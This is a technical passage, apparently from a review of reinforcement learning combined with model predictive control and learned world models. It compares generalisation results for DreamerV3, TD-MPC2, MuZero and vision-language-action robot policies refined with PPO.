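MPC ignores everything after the end of its plan. A delivery robot that plans five metres ahead may turn into a dead end because the first five metres are clear. A longer plan would reveal the dead end but take more computation. Reinforcement learning can instead estimate the cost of everything after the plan ends, and MPC adds this estimate, called a terminal value, to the plan's cost. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) uses a terminal value so that a truck needs to plan only one to five steps ahead.

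In Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah's *Soft MPCritic* (2026), the cost of a plan with H steps is

ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ℓ_H₋₁ + γᴴQ

Each ℓ is the cost of one step, and Q is a network's estimate of the later cost from the final predicted state and action. The controller samples many random plans, gives each a weight proportional to exp(−cost/λ), and averages their actions using these weights. If three plans cost 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 and λ = 0.1, they get weights of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, ignoring a term for control effort. The controller carries out the first averaged action and plans again. The algorithm trains Q on the same planner's estimates of the cost from each recorded situation, so Q learns to suit the planner that will use it.

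The test used a simulated drone that had to fly laps around a ring, avoid four obstacles, and stay within limits on tilt and speed. Plain sampling-based MPC could not reliably complete laps within the limits, even with a perfect model and the same 20-step horizon. The hybrid learned to do so within 200,000 steps, while SAC needed many more. The hybrid had to learn its model from data, and its performance suffered when it used a single learned model, because the model's errors distorted both the plans and the training of Q. Planning with four separately trained models reduced the problem.

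Banker and colleagues did not change the drone's dynamics after training, so their results are evidence of better planning and faster learning, but not of robustness. A terminal value could even become a weakness after a change. If a delivery robot gets a heavier load, an engineer can correct the mass in the model, but Q still reflects the old load. Predictions within the horizon would then be right, but the estimate of what happens beyond it could be wrong.

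### Computing time and constraints

All these designs except guided policy search need a model-based calculation while the robot is running, and most also need a great many during training. The table shows how much computation this takes for Romero and colleagues' drone.

| Policy | Training time | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 minutes | 0.5 ms |
| Hybrid, two-step plan | 11.5 hours | 13.5 ms |
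| Hybrid, five-step plan | 22 hours | 37.5 ms |
| Hybrid, ten-step plan | 39.6 hours | 69.9 ms |

The drone needs an action every 20 ms, so only the two-step plan was fast enough. The researchers used a Python implementation, so faster code would help. Jeon and colleagues' residual policy took three to four hours to train, compared with half an hour for their end-to-end policy. DTC took two weeks to train on 4,096 simulated robots, although it was usable after about a day. The planner's guidance did not reduce the amount of experience needed, although Jenelten and colleagues had expected it to.

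DTC avoids delays during deployment by running the planner separately, so the policy uses the latest available plan at each step without waiting for a new one. A linear base controller needs even less computation, and Yonezawa and colleagues ran theirs and its small correcting network on an embedded processor.

How well a hybrid satisfies constraints depends on whether the learned part comes before or after MPC. In Romero and colleagues' design, MPC comes last, so every action stays within the motor limits in its model. But their MPC cannot enforce limits on the drone's position or speed, and the policy learns to avoid gates only through the reward. In a residual design, the learned correction comes after MPC and can break limits that MPC had satisfied. It can also prevent problems that MPC has no constraint against. Jeon and colleagues' MPC had no constraint to stop the robot's knees from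 colliding, and they did collide in fast turns. The residual policy prevented these collisions by learning to raise the body and swing the legs differently.

Soft MPCritic adds a large penalty to plans that break a limit, so they have almost no influence when a better plan is available. But if every sampled plan breaks a limit, the controller still averages them and acts on the result. Guaranteeing that the robot stays within its limits would require checking the action after all the learned parts have run, and that check would be only as reliable as its model and its estimate of the robot's state.

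## Experiments with learned world models

Most of the hybrid controllers above used models that engineers had written. An agent can also learn its model from experience, without equations of motion, but that experience limits how accurate its predictions can be. Most experiments on environment shift use Dreamer, which trains a policy with a world model, or TD-MPC, which uses one to plan each action.

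### Training a policy on predicted experience

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. Its training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the program stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. The world model learns from these recordings. One network compresses each observation into a short description, and a recurrent network summarises the past. From this summary, the model predicts the next description before the next observation arrives. It also learns to predict rewards and to reconstruct the original observation.
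3. The policy practises inside the model. From a recorded situation, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the two continue in this way for up to 16 steps.

With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 16 steps away still counts for 95% of its value. Much of the return can therefore come after the predicted steps, and a critic network estimates that part.

In the real environment, Dreamer's trained policy chooses actions directly, without planning, so it acts much like a model-free policy with memory. The world model can help in new conditions only through what the policy learned in training and through the description of the current situation that the model gives the policy.

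### Planning each action with a learned model

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses its model at every step. It compresses observations but never reconstructs them. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to better control. Their model instead learns to predict the next compressed description, the reward and the later return.

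The planner chooses an action by first sampling many short action sequences. As in Soft MPCritic, it scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards within the plan to Q, a learned estimate of the return after the plan ends. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones, repeats this process a few times, and carries out the first action. Some of the sequences come from a learned policy, which speeds up the search.

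Hansen and colleagues used the same settings for TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, and it beat earlier methods in each of four groups of tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

### Reasons for and against expecting better generalisation

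A dynamics model could remain useful when the goal changes. If the delivery robot has to take parcels to the shop instead of the locker, its wheels still respond to commands the same way, so a planner could combine the old dynamics with a new reward. TD-MPC2 would also need a new Q-function, because the old one estimates returns for the old goal. Dreamer would need to retrain its policy, although it could do much of this inside the model without driving the robot.

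Unlike a policy that outputs only actions, a world model also produces prediction errors that can signal that something has changed, as the surprise measure did for failed sensors.

A world model learns from limited data, just as a policy does, and a planner tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 10, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 15. Searching through more plans increases the overestimate.

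In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on recordings of experts pushing a T-shaped block into position. TD-MPC2 succeeded in 12% of tests, while a policy that imitated the recordings succeeded in 75%. Maes and colleagues suspect that TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike those in the recordings, for which its predictions were wrong. Three other world models succeeded in 78% to 94% of tests, so the problem does not affect every design equally. TD-MPC2 normally collects new data as it learns, which gives it a chance to find and correct such errors, but a frozen model in a changed environment cannot do this.

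Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most planning agents that generate their own intermediate targets pursue them even when they are impossible to reach. Adding a learned check that rejects impossible targets significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

### From one room to another

The case for reuse is strongest when the rules of movement stay exactly the same. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with FourRooms, a grid world where an agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell. Forward moves fail only if something blocks the way, and these rules hold in every room.

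They trained two model-based agents in one 13 × 13 room for 100,000 steps, with six training runs each. One agent was the original TD-MPC. The other, Dyna-Q, uses its model to generate extra practice for a network that scores actions. Mesbah and Wu then froze the models and tested their predictions for every possible move in all four rooms, using the measure

gap = log₁₀(prediction error in the test situation / average error in the training room)

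A gap of 0 means that predictions are as accurate as in training, and a gap of 2 means that the error is 100 times as large.

The results depended heavily on what the agent observed. Prediction errors grew in the new rooms when the agent received its global coordinates and direction, especially in the room where both coordinates lay outside the training range. Predictions stayed much more accurate when it instead received its direction and its distances to the nearest obstacles. For agents that received both kinds of information, accuracy was between these two results.

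Moving forward in a given direction changes a coordinate by 1 in every room, but a network trained only on coordinates from 0 to 12 can fit its data without learning that 20 becomes 21. Distances, by contrast, cover a similar range of values in all the rooms. If there are three free cells ahead, a forward move leaves two, wherever the room is.

The rooms also had different layouts, so Mesbah and Wu ran a cleaner test in which they moved the training room by 26 or 39 cells without changing anything inside it. Coordinate-based predictions became increasingly inaccurate, while distance-based ones were again much more stable. Compressing the observations did not solve the problem. In the training room, a simple classifier could read the agent's direction from TD-MPC's compressed description, but after a shift it sometimes failed, most severely when the agent observed absolute positions.

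This is clear evidence that a model can fail to carry over rules that have not changed. But training in a single room did little to teach the networks to treat all locations alike, and training in more varied rooms might have done so. Mesbah and Wu also acknowledge that the distance observations were well suited to the test, because moving a room leaves them unchanged. The study is small and does not test DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or any model-free agent.

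It also measures one-step prediction, not success at a task. A large gap may be harmless if the training error was tiny. Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was a poor guide to success in their block-pushing task. Errors rose as conditions became less familiar, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

Their results on task success were still discouraging. With nothing changed, two of their world models each succeeded in 50.8% of runs in these tests. Changing the background colour reduced that to 6% for both. When the pusher's shape was changed, one model succeeded in 26% of runs and the other in 52%.

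### Planning on new Procgen levels

Most research on generalisation concerned model-free agents when Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) ran one of the most careful comparisons with a model-based agent, in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They used MuZero, which learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of actions, then searches through a tree of possible futures. They built the model-free agent with the same network, replay strategy and code.

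Both agents trained on 500 levels of each Procgen game at the hard setting, for 30 million frames. The table gives average scores on new levels, where 1 is the maximum.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.36 |
| Model-free, but also trained to make MuZero's predictions | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also learning to recognise which images follow | 0.63 |
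| MuZero, also predicting its own future descriptions | 0.64 |

The second row separates the effect of learning a model from the effect of using it. Learning to predict raised the model-free agent's score by 0.09, even though the agent didn't plan with its predictions. Using the model to choose actions and improve training added another 0.05. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network learned by predicting, and a model-free policy can get some of that benefit too.

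The last three agents learned to predict other things about the environment besides rewards and values. These extra prediction tasks barely improved scores on new levels when agents had only 10 training levels, but they helped a lot with 100 or more. The benefit remained when Anand and colleagues compared agents with equal training scores, so faster learning doesn't fully explain it.

Model-based agents no longer outperform model-free ones so clearly on Procgen. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 beat PPO by a wide margin after 50 million frames, but only matched PPG, a well-tuned model-free method.

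Anand and colleagues also tested whether a model helps with new goals. They used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as opening a door and is then tested on tasks it has never practised. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded at new ones 26.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the model-free agent. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 17.7% and 10.8%. MuZero had also learned the training tasks better, which may explain part of its lead.

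Reconstructing images, which had helped on Procgen, made little difference here. Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may have been accurate only around the training tasks, and that the lack of information about the new reward may have been the main obstacle. When both agents were then trained further on the new tasks, MuZero did better than the other agent if the initial training had covered 10 tasks (94.1% against 80.1%), but not if it had covered 45 (76.7% against 78.1%).

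Hansen and colleagues found a similar benefit from letting a trained agent practice on new tasks. They trained a TD-MPC2 agent on 70 tasks, then gave it 20,000 steps of practice on 10 new ones. It scored about twice as high on the new tasks as an agent that started from scratch. They did not compare it with a model-free agent trained on the same 70 tasks.

### Giving a world model the physics

When an environment's physics change, a world model may need information about the context. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) gave DreamerV3 the true physical values. One version received them as part of each observation. The other, called cRSSM, fed them separately into the model's recurrent network, its reward and image predictions, and the policy, so the model does not have to store them while it predicts ahead.

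The tasks were CartPole, with varying gravity and pole length, and a simulated two-legged walker, with varying gravity and motor strength. The next table gives scores for conditions in which both properties were outside the training range. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches an agent trained for those conditions.

| Training | CartPole, images | Walker, measurements | Walker, images |
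|---|---|---|---|
| Standard physics only | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Varied physics, values hidden | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Varied physics, values added to observations | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Varied physics, cRSSM | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Varied training helped in every column, but giving the agent the physics values had mixed effects. It more than doubled the score on CartPole from images, but on the walker task with direct body measurements, the agent without the values did best. Across all their experiments, Prasanna and colleagues found that cRSSM performed best on average. All three agents with varied training scored at least 0.95 inside the training range, so the differences between them are in how well they extrapolate beyond it.

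A real robot seldom has access to these values. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DALI, a method that adds a network to infer the context from recent observations and actions. The network compresses them into a few numbers and is trained so that these numbers help predict the next observation. DALI then passes the numbers to DreamerV3's world model.

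One test was ball-in-cup, in which the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times Earth's in training and from 0.1 to 2 times in testing. String length also varied. The table compares scores outside the training ranges. It shows the better of two versions for the agents that received the true values, and the best DALI version for each task.

| DreamerV3 agent | Ball-in-cup, measurements | Ball-in-cup, images | Walker, measurements |
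|---|---|---|---|
| Varied physics, values hidden | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| True values provided | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Values inferred by DALI | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

DALI's largest gain, 96% on ball-in-cup from images, only raised a very low score to a low one. Within the training range, every method scored at least 0.92. With images of the walker, an agent that received the true values scored 0.78, slightly better than DALI's 0.76.

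Röder and colleagues think that agents given the true values may overfit to the ones seen in training. The inferred numbers may instead capture what matters for movement, as RMA's did for walking robots. When the researchers changed one of the eight numbers, the model predicted a ball on a shorter string that also accelerated faster. It makes sense for one number to combine string length and gravity, because a shorter string and stronger gravity both make a pendulum swing faster.

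### Replanning when predictions go wrong

Making a new plan at every step takes a lot of computation with a large network. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, let the agent keep following its old plan while events match the predictions. AdaReP measures the distance d between the predicted and actual situations. It also estimates the sensitivity L, which is how far the situation moves for an action of a given size. The agent replans when d exceeds

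ε = ε₀ exp(−αd − βL)

where ε₀, α and β are settings and the method averages d and L over recent steps. Suppose ε₀ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5. With d = 0.2 and L = 0.4, the limit is 0.67 and the old plan continues. With d = 0.6 and L = 1, the limit falls to 0.33 and the agent replans. When a robot opens a door, for example, small hand movements near the hinge turn the door a long way, so AdaReP replans more often there.

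On 30 simulated control tasks, AdaReP reduced TD-MPC2's use of its model by 54.5% while closely matching its average score. A real robot arm succeeded in 36 of 50 trials with AdaReP and 34 of 50 with replanning at every step, and AdaReP used the model over 80% less. When Cheng and colleagues disturbed the simulated state, the agent replanned more often and maintained its success rate. Noisy or blurred images also caused extra replanning, even when the model's predictions of the state were accurate.

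The experiments show that prediction errors can indicate when a plan is out of date. However, the baseline was the same model with constant replanning, so the experiments measure saved computation rather than better generalisation.

Replanning also does not correct a wrong model. If the delivery robot's model has a wheel response of b = 1 but the true response is 2.5, the robot's errors keep growing however often it replans, as they did under the fixed steering rule with k = 1. The robot can work out the true response from its first prediction error, but it has to use that information to change its model.

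In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a drone with a DreamerV3-style model could fly without sensor readings by using predicted states and depth images, but its errors grew the longer it flew this way. The paper recommends regular sensor updates for longer flights.

### Measured and expected advantages over model-free training

The evidence that learned world models help is strongest for new levels of familiar games, where Anand and colleagues compared agents that differed in little besides the model. On new goals, MuZero did better without further practice, but its lead after practice was inconsistent. Neither experiment tested whether a planner given the new reward could reuse the dynamics it had already learned, so that benefit is still mostly expected rather than demonstrated.

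*DREAMer-VXS* (2025) provides some direct evidence on new layouts. It trained a Dreamer-type agent and two model-free agents, SAC and TD3, to explore one simulated environment, then tested them in an unfamiliar maze. In training, the Dreamer-type agent's return was 9% higher than SAC's and 14% higher than TD3's. In the maze, its lead grew to 40% over SAC and 73% over TD3. The paper credits the world model, but Dreamer also has memory, which is useful for exploring a maze and is absent from standard SAC and TD3. The same difference makes it harder to attribute DreamerV3's lead in the camera-blackout tests to its world model.

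A world model has no clear advantage when only the scenery changes, as the model-free agents in VIGOR's visual tests showed. Which world model did better depended on the task. Park and colleagues report that DreamerV3 scored 796 on a walking task with altered images and TD-MPC2 scored 642, but on a task of spinning an object, DreamerV3 scored 268 and TD-MPC2 644. Adding VIGOR's training rules to DreamerV3 improved its scores on all six movement tasks but lowered its score on a lifting task from 24 to 13.

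World models are expected to cope better than model-free policies with changes in physics, but this has not yet been shown. Prasanna et al. and Röder et al. compared versions of Dreamer with one another, not with model-free policies. A fair test would give a model-free policy the same history of observations and actions and the same varied training, as RMA does. Without such a test, we can't tell whether DALI's gains depend on the world model or only on inferring the context.

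## Pretrained robot policies refined by reinforcement learning

The Pong agents started from random weights and could learn only from one game. Reinforcement learning can instead start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network trained first on images and text, mostly from the web, and then on recordings of robots at work. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", the model outputs the robot's next movement. It is an end-to-end policy, although an ordinary controller may still convert the model's hand movements into joint commands.

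### From web data to robot actions

OpenVLA is an open model built around a language model with 7 billion weights. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), it divides the range of each action value into 256 bins and outputs a bin number as it would output a word. If the hand could move between −2.56 and 2.56 cm in one step, each bin would cover 0.02 cm. Two other models, π₀ and π₀.₅, turn random noise into a short sequence of continuous movements. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), π₀ learned from many kinds of robot, and π₀.₅ added web data and human instructions.

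During pretraining, the model learns robot skills by imitation. Reinforcement learning can then refine them, usually in a simulator. Pretraining makes reinforcement learning much easier. A network with random weights might never put a carrot on a plate by chance, so it would learn nothing from a reward given only for success. A pretrained model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten can start learning from that reward almost immediately.

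Pretraining might also supply variety that a simulator lacks. A network can learn what a screwdriver looks like from pictures on the web, even if the simulator's 16 objects don't include one. But recognising a screwdriver doesn't mean the network can pick it up.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tested what reinforcement learning adds to OpenVLA in a simulated pick-and-place task. One version was trained to imitate 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, while the other was trained to imitate only 140 demonstrations and then trained further with PPO. Training for both varied the tabletop surface, the object and the positions of items. The last two columns of the table give success in each test as a share of success in familiar conditions, which helps to distinguish better generalisation from greater overall skill.

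| Test | Imitation | PPO | Share kept, imitation | Share kept, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong image disturbance | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
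| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

The PPO policy scored higher in every row, but its lead with new tables and receptacles came almost entirely from being better at the task before anything changed. Its advantage was clearest when execution was disturbed. The motion planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps or moved objects, so the imitation policy had no examples of recovery and carried on towards the wrong place. The PPO policy made its own mistakes in training and learned to correct them. More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the imitation policy's performance levelled off at about 16,000 demonstrations.

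*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger imitation policy, trained on fewer demonstrations and stopped early. The two methods nearly tied on visual changes, at 74% for imitation and 76% for PPO. PPO still led on changes of object, receptacle and wording (75% against 60%), and by a wide margin on disturbed execution (82% against 46%). Most configurations had only two training runs, but the pattern matches the original study.

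More imitation before reinforcement learning sometimes gave worse results. After a million steps of PPO, a policy that started from the strong imitation policy succeeded in 51% of the execution tests, compared with 67% for one that started from the lightly trained model. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a network fitted closely to demonstrations becomes harder to change. Starting from the lightly trained model and penalising it, early in training, for departing from the imitation policy raised the success rate to 79%.

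### Practice in generated 3D worlds

Both studies used one simulated task with a fixed collection of objects. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of training scenes instead. A language model turned each task description into a layout, and a generator built the objects and background. The researchers could use 85% of the resulting scenes without manual correction. They refined a π₀ model on up to 50 scenes, keeping the total amount of practice the same, and tested it on 50 others.

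| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in new scenes | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 |

The gap between training and new scenes shrank by 38.5 points. Performance rose by 24.7 points in new scenes and fell by 13.8 in the training scenes, where the policy had less practice per scene. Variety helped a great deal, as it did in CoinRun, but 50 scenes were enough here, whereas CoinRun took thousands of levels. Pretraining may explain the difference, but the two tasks are too unlike to establish that.

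Before refinement, the model succeeded in only 9.6% of attempts in the new scenes. After practice in a single scene, it succeeded in 53.2%. Some of that gain probably came from getting used to the simulator, since the model had learned from recordings of real robots.

Generated scenes also helped partly because they resembled the test scenes. Choi and colleagues refined another policy on three human-designed scenes. It succeeded 36.5% of the time in the new generated scenes, about 25 points less than policies refined on three generated scenes. When the objects came from a different generator, the difference was only about 12 points (38.4% against 50.0%). Even with 50 training scenes, success with those objects was 63.3%, a gap of 17.2 points.

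Tests on a real arm avoid the problem of the model adapting to the simulator, because the original model had learned from real recordings. In 12 scenes, some with objects not used in the reinforcement learning, the original model succeeded in 26 of 120 trials and the refined one in 90 of 120. Poor execution, such as a missed grasp, contributed to failure in 67% of the original model's trials and 18% of the refined model's. Misunderstanding the task contributed to failure in 18% and 7% of trials, respectively.

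### Is it the practice or the extra data?

The refined model in that test had also been trained far more on this task, so extra imitation might have produced some of the same gain. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) included a comparison with extra imitation in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*. They trained OpenVLA and π₀.₅ on 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as opening a drawer, then added 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, and finally reinforcement learning in the simulator. The table gives average success on a real arm. Each figure comes from 164 trials of one trained model per task.

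| Training | OpenVLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Simulated data helped, and practice in the simulator added about 20 points more. On the pick-and-place task, the refined π₀.₅'s performance also dropped the least with new kinds of object or unfamiliar starting poses.

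Visual variety alone does not seem to account for the gain. Shi and colleagues trained another π₀.₅ model on 1,000 copies of the real pick-and-place recordings with altered scenery. It succeeded in 67.2% of trials, no better than the 71.9% achieved with the original recordings, while the model with reinforcement learning reached 81.3%. The 14-point difference between the altered-scenery model and the reinforcement learning model is suggestive, but with 64 trials each, it could be partly chance.

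Pretraining alone was also not enough to make reinforcement learning work. Without simulated demonstrations to start from, the pretrained policy had learned almost nothing after three million steps of practice in the simulator. None of these comparisons measures how much pretraining contributes to generalisation, because that would require training the same large network without pretraining.

### When practice reinforces the wrong habit

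In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a weakness that reinforcement learning did little to fix. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks in which each instruction usually goes with one arrangement of objects. A policy can therefore respond to an instruction with a familiar movement, without checking where the named object is.

π₀.₅ coped well with new wording but often failed when two objects swapped places. In 69% of 381 targeted tests, it followed a movement it knew from training instead of the one it needed. It was not blind to the scene. When the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted the one in the familiar place, the robot followed the shifted object in all nine tests, although it was the wrong one.

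They then compared two ways to fix this: running PPO on the original tasks, and adding mirrored versions of the training scenes to the demonstrations so that the same instruction required a different movement. The table gives success with swapped positions, based on 500 trials per figure and one training run per method.

| Group of tasks | Imitation | Imitation, then PPO | Imitation with mirrored scenes, then PPO |
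|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55.4% | 55.4% | 69.4% |
| Object | 23.8% | 22.4% | 68.6% |
| Goal | 40.2% | 40.4% | 45.8% |
| Long | 15.2% | 16.0% | 27.0% |

PPO raised success during training from about 80% to 88%, but did not improve success when object positions were swapped. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose PPO policy did well with objects in new positions. A likely explanation is that their training moved the objects in every episode, so a policy that ignored the scene would have earned little reward. In LIBERO, the familiar movement kept earning the reward, so PPO training did not favor a different one.

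The mirrored scenes were like test data in that they were chosen to teach what the test would measure. However, Chen and colleagues measured the distances between layouts and found that none of the 2,000 swapped test layouts closely matched a mirrored one. They also repeated the experiment on a real arm with 400 demonstrations per policy. A policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions, while one trained on matched pairs of demonstrations from four layouts succeeded in 35 of 40, so the variety of the data mattered far more than the amount.

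Reinforcement learning can also refine a policy on many tasks at once. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that practicing a diverse set of tasks together improved performance on later tasks without further practice on them.

### Losing breadth during refinement

A model can lose what it learned in pretraining when its later training is narrow. The clearest cases come from imitation learning. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a model trained on expert demonstrations of new tasks reached 93% success on them, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%. In another test, training on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube made a robot worse at following other instructions. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) also describes a policy that performs its new skill but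 becomes hard to direct with new instructions.

General visual knowledge can disappear too. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained a vision-language model only on robot data, and its score on POPE, a test of recognising which objects are in an image, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing on POPE's yes-or-no questions would score around 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. This makes it hard to tell how much it could still recognise.

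Reinforcement learning can be much gentler. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, refined a version of OpenVLA on one task after another, without returning to earlier ones. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 32, B and A together contain only 1.6% as many weights as W₀. The next table shows how changing one part of the method at a time affected results on one group of LIBERO tasks.

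| Method | Success on practised tasks | Success on other tasks | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 81.2% | 57.1% | +5.6 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 1.1% | −50.4 |
| Without LoRA | 7.3% | 0.0% | −51.5 |
| Much smaller network | 13.1% | 0.0% | −56.2 |

Hu and colleagues attribute part of this to which actions the two kinds of training learn from. Imitation raises the probability of a demonstrated action even if the model would almost never have chosen it, which can require large changes to the network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already tries, so the policy's behaviour changes more gradually. The results without LoRA show that this protection is not sufficient on its own. The small network also had different pretraining, so its failure may not be due to its size. The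 "other tasks" came from the same benchmark, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills less similar to the practised ones.

Reinforcement learning in a narrow range of conditions can make even a large pretrained model worse at handling others. One of Chen and colleagues' policies, which had learned from mirrored scenes, succeeded in 31.6% of the long tasks with swapped positions, but in 23.6% after PPO on the original scenes. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, policies that kept imitating real demonstrations while training in the simulator did substantially better on the real arm than policies that trained there without them.

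Other remedies restrict how far the network can change. *RAFT* (2026) lists several, including RETAIN, which blends the weights from before and after refinement. Such limits can hold back learning. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, adding RETAIN lowered the success rate on the practised tasks from 81.2% to 66.0% and on the other tasks from 57.1% to 53.7%.
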